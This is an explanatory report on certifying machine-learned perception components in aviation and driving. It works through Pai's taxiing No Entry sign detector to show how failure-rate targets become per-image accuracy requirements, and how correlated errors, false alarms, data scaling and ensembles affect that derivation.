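# Raising a learned component's accuracy to meet a certified failure-rate target, and how errors shift between operating conditions

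## Failure-rate targets and why learned components complicate them

In safety certification, a regulator or an independent assessor decides whether a system is safe enough to enter use. In aviation and several other industries, the decision rests partly on a failure-rate target, the highest acceptable average probability of a harmful failure per hour, flight or occasion of use. Engineers developed such targets for hardware, which wears out and breaks. Developers now want to use learned components for some functions. A learned component consists of a model trained on data and the processing before and after it, and it gives wrong answers even when nothing in it has broken. If it gives too many to meet the target, developers can try to make it more accurate, but a change that lowers the average error rate can also create new errors in fog, at night or on rare objects.

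Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes a system of this kind for taxiing aircraft. A forward-facing camera films the ground ahead, a neural network looks for No Entry signs in each image, and a simple rule confirms a sign once the network finds one in enough images within a short run. The system then warns the crew that they are close to a restricted area. Suppose the developer trains a new version that misses fewer signs overall. The certifier will want to know in which conditions the remaining misses occur, and the developer has to answer in the certification case, the structured argument and evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The new version is better if the misses are spread evenly across weather and lighting. But if they cluster in fog at dusk, they occur when the pilots, whose own lookout is the main protection, are also least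 likely to see the sign.

### From hazard to target

The target comes from a hazard analysis. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and consider what would happen if each one stopped working or worked wrongly. They assign each outcome to a severity class, which sets the allowed probability. For airliners in the United States, the current method is in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Engineers have to use judgement when they classify an outcome, and they consider anything that would make the failure more or less serious, such as bad weather or a crew able to notice and correct the problem. In the taxiing example, the camera only backs up the pilots, so the analysis that Pai adopts rates a missing alert as minor.

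| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
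| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The effects and probabilities come from the FAA. The letters grade how rigorously the developer must work, and they come from *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA (SC-VTOL + MOC)* (2024), published by the European regulator EASA, which pairs them with the same four probabilities for small aircraft that take off vertically. For the smallest of these aircraft, with at most one passenger aboard, EASA relaxes both requirements, allowing a catastrophic failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour and accepting level C. Neither agency expects a calculation for minor conditions. A regulator might therefore never ask for the sign detector's failure probability, so the detector is more useful for illustrating the method than as a hard case. The FAA expects detailed analysis, usually with numbers, when a failure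 could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from fairly rough estimates. According to the FAA, British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby (2011) derives the same number differently in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours, and if none of a hundred catastrophic conditions is to occur in that time, each is allowed a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Modern fleets are much larger, as Rushby points out, but the figure has stayed as a convention.

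Meeting the failure-rate target is also not enough, because the FAA's rules don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable. On a plain reading, a design would break this rule if one wrong answer from one component would destroy the aeroplane, no matter how accurate that component was.

After the aircraft-level target is set, engineers divide it among the parts of the system, commonly using a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the bad outcome. The developer of the learned component must then convert that component's share into a permitted miss rate per image.

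### Per hour and per demand

A failure rate per hour suits a function that works continuously, such as flight control. A sign detector has to act when a sign appears. Each such occasion is a demand, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function fails on a demand chosen at random from its real use. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, sets separate targets for the two measures. According to the figures that Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard's strictest integrity level corresponds to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for functions that rarely have to act, and to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for functions in constant use. Converting between the two measures requires knowing how often demands arise. For example, a component that meets two demands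 an hour and fails on one in a thousand has a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻³ per hour.

Hourly averages can hide a concentrated risk. If a failure can only happen during landing, spreading its probability over a ten-hour flight makes it look ten times rarer. The FAA does not allow this. A failure tied to one phase of flight has to meet the target in that phase, and the analyst applies the requirement per flight. Weather is treated similarly. If an aeroplane is designed to operate in a given condition, such as landing in very low visibility, the analyst should usually give that condition a probability of 1. The FAA accepts lower probabilities for some conditions, and applicants can propose others if they have the data. Read literally, though, the rule leaves a developer little room to argue that a detector's weakness in fog is tolerable because fog is rare.

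### Why ordinary software gets a level of rigour

This arithmetic does not apply to conventional software. A program fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, not because it corrodes or fatigues, and it will fail again whenever the same circumstances recur. Nobody can test every state of a complex system, so aviation relies on development assurance, meaning planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected such mistakes. The development assurance level sets how much of this work they must do, with A, the highest level, reserved for the most severe consequences. Under DO-178B, the software guidelines in force when Rushby was writing, level A carried 66 objectives, level B 65, level C 57 and level D 28. Its successor, DO-178C, contains an explicit warning, which Daniels and Tudor quote, that a software level does not imply a failure rate.

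Each severity class has a tolerable failure rate, but the extra work required at the higher levels only produces evidence of correctness. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is not obvious how more evidence of correctness makes failures rarer. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue that the link is indirect. Assurance gives confidence that faults are rare, and from that an assessor infers a low probability of failure. It is not expected to find faults, and finding them would cast doubt on the development process. Rushby makes the idea more precise with a probability of perfection, the assessor's degree of belief that the software will never have a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfect software never fails, so the chance of a failure on a given demand is the chance that the software is imperfect multiplied by the chance that imperfect software fails on that demand. More rigour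 lowers the chance that the software is imperfect.

Learned perception cannot take this route. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), it will never be perfect, because images are sometimes ambiguous, training data have gaps and wrong labels, and models pick up accidental cues. One system for telling bears from dogs, for example, relied on snow in the background. The first factor in Rushby's product, the probability that the component is imperfect, is then 1 or close to it, and rigour in development cannot reduce it. Meeting the failure-rate target therefore depends on how often the imperfect component fails.

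Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, reported that aviation's standards writers disagreed about whether a failure rate makes sense for a learned model, as engineers had long disagreed about ordinary software. A draft EASA paper accepted failure rates for learned models, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position on software.

The arguments in the older debate over software failure rates apply to learned components to varying degrees. Supporters of such rates accept that a program always fails in the same circumstances, but argue that nobody can predict when those circumstances will arise, so failures occur at random. Daniels and Tudor object that the chance of success is not the same on every run. Programs can keep state between runs, so a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run will cause a failure after 65,535 successes. Operating conditions also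 change. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without fault before failing on 29 February 2020.

The memory objection hardly applies to the network in the taxiing example, because the network's answer depends only on the current image, although the component around it combines several images. The objection about surroundings still fully applies, because a failure probability for a learned model is meaningful only if someone has specified the surroundings.

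### What a model's failure probability is

Pai's definition is short. A static model, one that has stopped learning before it enters service, always gives the same answer to the same input. Some inputs it always gets right and others it always gets wrong. What varies is which input comes next. The model's failure probability is therefore the total probability, in real use, of the inputs it gets wrong:

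P(failure) = Σ P(x) · e(x), summed over all inputs x

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the model answers x wrongly and 0 otherwise. Only P(x) involves chance, and it depends on airports, weather and traffic.

Nobody can list every possible image, so engineers work with coarser units. The operational design domain is the full set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. An operating condition is a part of this domain, such as fog at dusk, within which engineers treat the failure rate as roughly constant. The operational profile records how often each condition occurs in real use. The following invented figures show misses per 10,000 signs for two versions of a detector.

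| Operating condition | Share of signs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 95% | 20 | 10 |
| Fog at dusk | 5% | 40 | 120 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 21 | 15.5 |

The new version cuts the average miss rate by about a quarter but triples the miss rate in fog. At an airport where 30% of signs are seen in fog, the old version misses 26 in 10,000 and the new one 43, though neither model has changed. The new version is worse wherever more than one sign in nine is seen in fog. A failure probability therefore depends on both the model and the operational profile, and has to be stated for the two together. Daniels and Tudor likewise argue that a software reliability claim holds only for the version tested and only under an identical profile. The National Academies give the example of a system for reading medical scans that learns from patients at a university hospital,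 then makes more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients, because cases that were rare in training are common there.

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right. Generalisation error is the model's expected error on unseen inputs, drawn as they occur in use. Pai shows that this error equals the failure probability for a yes-or-no classifier when every mistake counts equally. Developers cannot observe generalisation error directly, so they estimate it from test data. A measured accuracy of 99% therefore indicates a failure probability of 1% only if the test images have the same mix of conditions as real use.

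Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake into one number. The miss rate is the share of real signs that the model fails to detect, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sign-free occasions on which it reports a sign. If only one image in a hundred contains a sign, a model that never reports a sign is 99% accurate but misses every one.

### What developers trade away

"Trade-off" can mean several things here, and an argument about one does not settle the others.

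The table shows errors moving between operating conditions. This is an example of error shifting, in which a change removes errors for some inputs, conditions or error types and adds them for others. For single inputs, the result is negative flips, cases that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. This tendency comes partly from training. The National Academies note that statistical learning usually reaches a low overall error rate by accepting worse performance on rare cases in return for better performance on common ones. Because foggy examples are scarce, an assessor will also seldom know the miss rate in fog as exactly as the table gives it. The assessor can instead state a confidence in improvement, the probability they assign to the new version being no less safe than the old.

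Misses can be traded for false alarms without retraining. If the taxiing system confirms a sign on fewer detections, it will miss fewer signs but raise more needless alerts. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of each error. A needless warning mostly distracts the crew, but the full system can also apply the brakes, so a false alarm could stop an aircraft on a taxiway. Pai's derivation leaves out false alarms, and he acknowledges that this makes his requirements too optimistic.

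Designers can also make a system safer by reducing its availability, the share of the time it can be used. A driving system meant for motorways, daylight and good weather could check its position and the visibility, and refuse to operate when either is unsuitable. Refusing to operate in fog removes the errors made in fog from the failure rate without changing the model, so a certifier shown a lower rate has reason to ask how often the new version refuses. In aviation, losing a function counts as a failure in its own right, and losing a taxi warning without the crew being told has its own severity class and target. The check can also be wrong, because it often depends on a learned component to recognise fog, and it will sometimes leave the system running in bad visibility or switch it off in clear air.

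## Working out the accuracy a failure-rate target requires

To turn a system's failure-rate target into an accuracy requirement, an engineer has to work out which combinations of wrong answers from the model make the system fail, and how likely those combinations are. Pai does this for the taxiing aircraft. He calculates that the network can miss the sign in one image out of ten and still meet the aircraft-level target for the alert, which is one malfunction per 1,000 flight hours. His calculation assumes that the network's misses on successive images are independent, though he accepts that they are not.

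### Sharing out the target

Once the post-processing software confirms a sign, a controller sends an alert to the flight warning system, which shows it to the crew. Pai's analysis leaves out the automatic braking.

The fault tree starts from a malfunction of the alert and works down to its causes. The alert malfunctions if it appears when there is no sign or fails to appear when there is one. The cause might be a fault in the warning system's display, a hardware failure elsewhere, or a wrong input to the controller from the learned component. Bugs in the conventional software could also cause a malfunction, but standard practice is to leave them out of the tree because developers address them through development assurance. The system has no backup channel, so any one of these causes is enough to make the alert malfunction. Their probabilities are small and roughly add up, so the learned component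 can have only part of the total.

Recommended practice allows only hardware failures in the calculation, so including the learned component departs from it. Pai justifies including it with his definition of a model's failure probability, which gives a number that can be used in a fault tree like any other.

Pai's tree revises one by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024), the case study that introduced this example. They treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai objects that an alert can be missing while the whole system is on and working. A learned component will usually fail in this way, so the correction matters even though he keeps their numbers.

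Those numbers give the learned component a budget of 4 missed signs per 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and encounters two signs. Pai calls the result a probability "per flight" in one place and "per taxi operation" in another, but dividing by two signs gives a probability per sign, which is a probability of failure on demand.

On that reading, the budget is consistent with the aircraft-level target. If each of two signs is missed on 2 in 10,000 flights, the average is 4 missed signs per 10,000 flights, whether or not the two misses are related. That is less than half the target of 1 in 1,000, which leaves room for other causes even if the flight lasts only an hour. Averaging over a four-hour flight would lower the hourly rate further, but the FAA doesn't allow cruise hours to be counted when a failure can only happen on the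 ground.

### From one sign to twelve images

The network has several chances to detect each sign, and how many depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 15.4 metres a second. It travels 46 metres during the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The network has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find and confirm the sign.

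Pai uses the 12-image window from Dmitriev and colleagues without repeating their derivation. Twelve images in 1.2 seconds is ten per second, which matches the minimum camera frame rate in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*. That case study, from the Institute of Flight System Dynamics at the Technical University of Munich, covers a similar sign detector.

The post-processing software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. This is a k-of-n rule, with k = 6 and n = 12. The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more images.

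Suppose the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, and a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. Any particular pattern of i misses and 12 − i detections then has probability pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ. There are C(12, i) such patterns, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Adding up every case with at least seven misses gives the binomial formula:

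P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

For example, if p = 0.1, there are 792 ways to choose seven of the 12 images, so the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The probability of eight or more misses adds only 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the system misses about 5 signs in 100,000.

To find the permitted miss rate, the engineer sets the sum equal to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and solves for p. Pai reads a value of about 0.124 off a graph. He then requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, so the network must find the sign in at least 90% of the test images that contain one. The difference between 0.1 and 0.124 is a margin for the gap between test results and real use, and it also determines how many test images he asks for (26,393). The confirmation rule also affects the limit. Requiring five detections would permit a miss rate of about 0.17, and requiring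 seven would permit only 0.083.

So a component that must catch 99.98% of signs can use a network that is right only 90% of the time. The accuracy requirement is this lenient almost entirely because of the independence assumption. The table compares two extreme cases under the same 6-of-12 rule. The target allows 2,000 missed signs per 10 million.

| Miss rate per image | Signs missed per 10 million if images fail independently | Signs missed per 10 million if all 12 images fail together |
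|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 39,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.124 | 2,000 | 1,240,000 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 0.0002 | practically none | 2,000 |

If images fail independently, halving the per-image miss rate from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts missed signs about a hundredfold, from about 5 in 100,000 to about 5 in 10 million. It takes seven misses to lose a sign, so halving the rate divides the probability of any particular set of seven misses by 2⁷, or 128. The overall improvement is slightly smaller because the remaining images also become more likely to be detections.

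### When the images fail together

If all 12 images fail together, the system misses a sign as often as the network misses a single image. The per-image miss rate p then has to be 0.0002, so the limit of 0.1 is 500 times too high. Halving p only halves the number of missed signs.

A real network will fall somewhere between these cases, but its errors will probably be highly correlated. At full taxiing speed, the aircraft moves about 17 metres between the first and last images. The sign looks about a quarter larger by the end, but the fog, the light and any dirt on the lens are the same. Because the network's answer depends only on the current image, it will often give the same answer to all 12 similar images.

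*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, distinguishes two situations. Sometimes an error is an isolated quirk of the model that changing a single pixel might correct, and the next frame is no more likely than usual to be wrong. But when the aircraft is in conditions that the training data barely covered, or where the task is inherently harder, an error on one frame makes an error on the next more likely. For the taxiing aircraft, repeated images therefore help least in conditions such as fog at dusk, where the network is also likely to be least accurate.

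Even a partial correlation can push the failure rate above the target. If the network misses one sign in 1,000 in every image of that sign, those signs alone are five times the allowance, yet they add only 0.001 to the per-image miss rate. A developer looking at overall accuracy would have trouble noticing the miss rate rise from 0.099 to 0.1.

Misses lose the most signs when they come in groups of exactly seven, which is worse than all of a sign's images failing together. Seven misses are enough to lose a sign, and any further misses on it do no additional harm. With p = 0.1, there are on average 1.2 misses per sign, so the system could miss at most 1.2 ÷ 7, or about 17%, of all signs. A developer who knew nothing about how misses cluster could guarantee the target only if 12p ÷ 7 were at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, which requires a per-image miss rate no higher than about 1 in 8,600.

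At the other extreme, a network that missed exactly every second image would never miss a sign, because six detections out of 12 are enough. Its per-image miss rate would be 0.5, which fails Pai's per-image requirement by a wide margin. Nobody expects a network to behave like this, but meeting the per-image requirement is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for meeting the sign-level target.

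### Independence as a design assumption

Pai grants that successive images are correlated and that the conditions for the binomial formula do not hold. He defends using the formula because he uses it only to set requirements. To show that the finished component meets them, the developer must test it on realistic, correlated image sequences instead of relying on the formula.

This defence is reasonable but limited. His list of requirements still includes the original one, that the component as a whole must miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. A component that meets this requirement is good enough, however its misses are distributed. But then the evidence of safety comes from the sign-level test, which counts each encounter with a sign once, no matter how many images it contains. The figure of 0.1 is a goal for the people training the network, and reaching it does not show that the component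 meets its target.

Pai also makes the stronger claim that the requirements meet the target "by construction" and represent the tolerable worst case. He reasons that a deterministic network could be right every time at best and wrong every time at worst. Random failure lies between these extremes, so any network that does at least as well as the random model should meet the target.

The claim doesn't follow if "as well" means having the same per-image miss rate. Two networks can both miss 10% of images, while one misses 5 out of 100,000 signs and the other misses 10,000 out of 100,000. The claim is trivially true if the network must also meet the sign-level requirement.

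A network can meet the per-image requirement and still miss too many signs in the sequence tests. The developer cannot then use the formula to work out how much more accurate the network has to be, because that depends on how its misses cluster. More training on easy images might lower the average miss rate without reducing the clustering.

Counting misses per window would at least reveal the problem early. If images failed independently at a rate of 0.1, about 28% of 12-image windows would contain no misses and 11% would contain three or more. If both percentages were higher than this, misses would be clustering. Pai does set a requirement on misses per window, a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187, which is the expected proportion of misses plus one standard deviation. This permits two misses in a window but not three. Even a network that behaved exactly as the formula assumes would exceed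 this ratio in 11% of windows, so the ratio could serve as a warning level but not as a limit on every window.

### Why the earlier study allowed 0.19

Dmitriev and colleagues had derived a much looser requirement. Their network could miss the sign in 19% of images, and their system confirmed a sign after five detections instead of six. According to Pai, they calculated the miss rate with the Poisson distribution but acknowledged that the binomial was more precise. He considers their justification for both choices weak.

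The Poisson distribution works well for counting rare events over many opportunities, but it fits poorly here because there are only twelve images, each with a nearly one-in-five chance of a miss. If the system needs five detections, it misses a sign when the network misses eight or more images. At a miss rate of 0.19, the binomial formula gives this a probability of about 4 in 10,000, which is twice the allowance per sign and happens to equal the budget for a whole flight before the halving.

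The choice of distribution explains only a small part of the difference between 0.19 and 0.1, since the binomial formula would still permit about 0.17 with five detections. Requiring a sixth detection lowers the limit to 0.124, and Pai's safety margin lowers it further to 0.1. Pai picks six from a range of workable values, so his reason for it is not much stronger than the reason for choosing five. Both calculations also treat the images as independent. Correlation between images could change the permitted miss rate by a factor of 500, far more than the rough halving from 0.19 to 0.1.

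### False alarms, unusual inputs and drift

The calculation omits false alarms because Pai assumes the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign, and analyses only the times when a sign is present. This omission is serious because the aircraft-level target covers unwanted alerts as well as missing ones, and false alarms have many more opportunities to occur than missed signs.

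Suppose the network wrongly finds a sign in 5% of sign-free images, and that the errors are independent. Six false detections in one window are enough to confirm a sign that isn't there, and this would happen in about one window in 90,000. Ten minutes of taxiing at ten images a second contains 500 separate windows, so the crew would get a false alert on about one taxi in 180. Even averaged over a four-hour flight, that rate exceeds the target for all malfunctions of the alert combined.

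False detections can cluster just as misses do. Cima and colleagues show an aircraft-detection network that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The helicopters in its training images had a rotor mount shaped somewhat like a cone. A system approaching such a cone could easily make the same mistake in image after image, so a rule that requires six detections would give little protection.

Other developers do set requirements for false alarms. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking in a car, treats braking for a nonexistent pedestrian as a separate hazard. Such braking could be fatal, and the driver could not counteract it, so the learned component has safety requirements for both missed pedestrians and false alarms. The TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics requires at least 95% precision from its sign detector,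 so at most one in 20 reported signs may be wrong. But to convert precision into false alarms per hour, an engineer also needs to know how often the system reports a sign.

Pai's calculation also omits robustness, meaning the network's performance on disturbed or abnormal inputs. He assumes that the camera works properly and that pre-processing adds nothing unwanted to the images. He thinks networks usually fail on abnormal inputs because their developers defined the operational design domain too narrowly. He proposes dividing the permitted error of 0.124 between abnormal inputs and ordinary unseen images, but leaves the method for future work. Reserving any of that error for abnormal inputs would make the requirement on ordinary images stricter.

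Finally, the miss rate can drift as the mix of inputs changes, for instance if the aircraft flies more often at night. Pai responds that engineers should define the operational design domain carefully and state how long they expect the mix of inputs to remain stable. The same steepness in the binomial formula that made extra accuracy so valuable also magnifies the effect of any rise in the miss rate. If the per-image miss rate rose from 0.1 to 0.15, the system would miss about 13 times as many signs as before, even with independent images, and more than three times as many as the target allows.

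### Starting from a bound on the average error

According to Pai, existing aviation guidance didn't explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a failure-rate target. His method starts with the target and works down to the network. Cima and colleagues start with what a developer can establish about the network's average error, then ask whether a system built around such a network is safe enough. Their example is a camera system that looks for other aircraft in flight.

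The starting point is a statistical guarantee:

expected error in use < error measured during development + ε

Here ε is an allowance for performance on unseen data, and it shrinks as the amount of data grows. The developer can apply the guarantee to several measures of error, and the analysis should cover both missed aircraft and false detections from the start. The guarantee holds only if the inputs in service come from the same distribution as the development data. The design therefore includes a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, and the developer has to estimate how often the monitor will fail to recognise one.

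The rest of the method treats the network as a noisy sensor. The network handles only single images, and a conventional tracking algorithm combines its detections over time. If the network misses an aircraft in one frame, the tracker can estimate the aircraft's position from earlier frames. Engineers have long experience with such trackers, which are easier to analyse than a network that processes whole video sequences.

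But standard tracking techniques also require the errors to average zero, have a known spread and be uncorrelated from frame to frame. A low average error guarantees none of these. Cima and colleagues therefore ask the developer to look for systematic errors and correct the training data where possible. If that doesn't work, they ask the developer to identify the conditions in which the errors occur and protect against them in some other way. They also recommend calculating average errors separately for different parts of the operating space, to find any region where errors come in runs.

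Both methods therefore have the same problem with correlated errors. Pai's method gives the training team a definite accuracy requirement at the start, but that requirement may be far too lenient. The method in the EASA and Daedalean report requires the developer to examine how errors are distributed before relying on the tracker, but it doesn't produce a simple accuracy requirement. It is also harder for outsiders to judge, because the public edition omits the fault tree and the tracking analysis for confidentiality.

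In a technical report for the FAA on a learned runway-alignment system, Paul, Prince and colleagues build safety arguments from explicit premises and rely less on a single accuracy figure. They assess the system at several levels to find failure conditions specific to machine learning.

The independence assumption matters more as the target gets stricter. Cima and colleagues classify a failure as hazardous if the system doesn't report a threatening aircraft and the crew don't know that it has failed. This classification depends on pilots looking out as carefully as they would without the system. On an autonomous aircraft, the same failure is catastrophic. The usual target for a hazardous failure is about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Suppose such a system met one threat an hour and used the 6-of-12 rule. If images failed independently, the network could miss the other aircraft in almost 4% of images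 and still meet the target. If they all failed together, it could miss the aircraft in only one image in ten million, a requirement about 400,000 times stricter.

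## Ways to raise accuracy and what each does to the failure rate

A developer whose network misses too many signs can improve the network or change the system around it so that fewer of its mistakes do harm. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains the difference by tracing the causes of a failure. Gaps in the training data or an unsuitable architecture leave the model with weaknesses, which he calls insufficiencies. Certain inputs, such as a sign in fog, expose a weakness, and the model gives a wrong answer. The whole component fails only if the post-processing doesn't correct or block that answer.

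Developers can prevent wrong answers with design-time measures, such as better training data, or catch them with operation-time measures, such as plausibility checks. Burton rates an operation-time measure by its diagnostic coverage, the proportion of errors of a given kind that it catches. If a model gives 100 wrong answers in 10,000 and a check catches 90 of them, the failure rate falls tenfold, just as it would if the model gave only 10 wrong answers. But the same check may have high coverage for one kind of error and almost none for another.

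### More data

In many experiments, a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data:

error = k · D⁻ᶜ

Here D is the amount of data, and k and c are constants that researchers estimate from their measurements. To divide the error by ten, the developer has to multiply the data by 10 to the power 1/c. If c is 0.3, that means about 2,150 times as much data, so a developer who starts with 1,000 hours of driving would need more than two million. Halving the error would take about ten times as much data.

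Recent measurements for driving models give slightly better exponents, but they also show a limit. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera-based model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's recordings. The model predicts the car's path, and they measured how far its predicted position three seconds ahead was from where the human driver actually went. The best fit had an exponent of about 0.4 and a floor:

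error = floor + k · D⁻ᶜ

More data shrinks only the second term. With an exponent of 0.4, shrinking that term tenfold takes about 300 times the data. After 8,192 hours the term made up only about 7% of the error, so on this fit no amount of further data of the same kind could reduce the total error by more than that. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. These estimates may be too low. When they fitted the curve to the smaller datasets, it predicted that the model would reach a certain error after 4,793 hours, but the model needed 8,192.

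Two studies from Waymo, the robotaxi company, found similar flattening. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) increased model size and data together. The error in predicting road users' movements followed a power law in computing effort, again with a constant added. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used up to 50 million examples to train models that detect objects from lidar, radar and camera data. The error kept falling, but with diminishing returns and without the clean power law known from language models. The team suspects that driving data are repetitive and that labels produced by another model limit what the new one can learn.

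A lower prediction error doesn't always mean fewer driving failures. Baniodeh and colleagues had their models drive a simulated car and counted a run as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver. Failures fell steadily as computing effort grew. In Naumann and colleagues' simulations, however, the average distance before the car left the drivable area stopped increasing at around 1 km, after only 256 hours of training data. They attribute this partly to the car drifting into positions that human drivers had never demonstrated.

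There is less evidence for rare conditions, and it suggests that error falls more slowly there as data is added. In Naumann and colleagues' data, lane keeping made up 92% of the driving and had an exponent of 0.413, while lane changes made up 3% and had an exponent of 0.348. Shrinking the reducible part of the error tenfold would therefore take about 260 times as much data for lane keeping and 750 times as much for lane changes. Lane changes are also harder, so the difference may not be due to rarity alone. The curves are for manoeuvres and don't give exponents for darkness or bad weather.

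Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for information in driving models' internal states about where nearby vehicles would go next. In a model that imitated human drivers, more data improved this information much more for simple cases such as straight driving than for turning and reversing. In simulated near-collisions, the models picked out the critical vehicle too late.

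A theory in *Effective Frontiers* (2026) may explain why rare cases slow progress. It treats the world as a collection of patterns, a few common and many rare, and assumes that a model learns a pattern only after seeing enough examples of it. The exponent is then (α − 1)/α, where α is larger when rare patterns make up less of the total. An α of 1.43 gives the exponent of 0.3 used above. If α is 1.1, the exponent drops to 0.09, and cutting the error tenfold would take a hundred billion times as much data.

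### Data for known weak spots

A developer who knows that the network is weak in fog can collect foggy images directly. If 5% of the training images show fog, getting ten times as many foggy images by random collection would make the whole dataset ten times larger, while adding only foggy images would make it 45% larger.

The advantage is larger for rarer classes. *SearchAD* (2026) describes a collection of 344,966 driving images in which each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250. A developer who wanted 2,500 examples of such a class would need to collect about 3.4 million images at random. Merging existing datasets may not help enough. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) combined 14 datasets and still had too few rare scenes.

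The developer first has to find the weak spots. In *MLEAP*, a 2024 study for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues recommend using the operational design domain to decide what data to collect before training, then using the trained model's behaviour to decide where to adjust the dataset. They tested methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative, and concluded that none was sufficient alone and all needed expert interpretation. Targeted collection changes the mix of conditions in the dataset, so the developer still needs separate test data that follow the operational profile.

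Augmentation is a cheaper way to vary the data. The developer alters existing images, for example by blurring or darkening them, and keeps the original labels. This can reduce errors under the disturbances the developer imitates, though it may raise them under others. It doesn't supply unfamiliar objects or situations, and artificial fog may not look much like real fog. Naumann and colleagues used augmentation to try to make their training images more like the simulator's, but the distance between failures didn't improve.

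### Larger models and ensembles

A larger model can make better use of the same data. When Naumann and colleagues roughly doubled the size of the network that processes the images, the model needed about 3,000 hours of driving data to match the smaller model's result after 8,192 hours, or 63% less. For lane changes, a less common manoeuvre, it needed 78% less. Li and colleagues compared a model with 96 million adjustable parameters to one with 483 million. On a standard detection score out of 100, the larger model raised the result from 76 to 82 for vehicles, from 67 to 75 for pedestrians and from 72 to 78 for cyclists.

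A larger model needs more onboard computation and may respond more slowly. Li and colleagues gained some of its benefit in a smaller model by training their smallest model to imitate their largest, which improved the small model's score by 4.7% over training on human labels alone. A certifier would still need to test the small model separately, because its errors may differ from those of the large one.

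An ensemble runs several networks on the same input and combines their answers. This can remove errors that only one network makes and reduce negative flips between versions. But networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained five small networks to recognise handwritten letters, each of which was right about 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, at least three of the five would have been right on more than 99% of letters. The measured figure was 92%, only about one percentage point better than a single network, with five times the computation.

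In a related test with pairs of networks, Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the inputs by how certain the networks were. The networks' errors coincided almost perfectly on the inputs where they were most certain, and much less where they were least certain. An ensemble is therefore least likely to correct confident errors, and a check on the network's own confidence would miss them too.

### Moving the decision threshold

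A detector usually gives each image a score and reports a sign when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold or requiring fewer detections to confirm a sign reduces misses but increases false alarms, and neither change needs retraining. The invented figures below compare two models after the developer sets each one's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate, original model | Miss rate, improved model |
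|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 31% | 6.7% |
| 2.3% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

A model's miss rate drops steeply and then flattens as its false-alarm rate rises. Changing the threshold only moves the model along this curve, while better training can lower the curve and make both kinds of error rarer.

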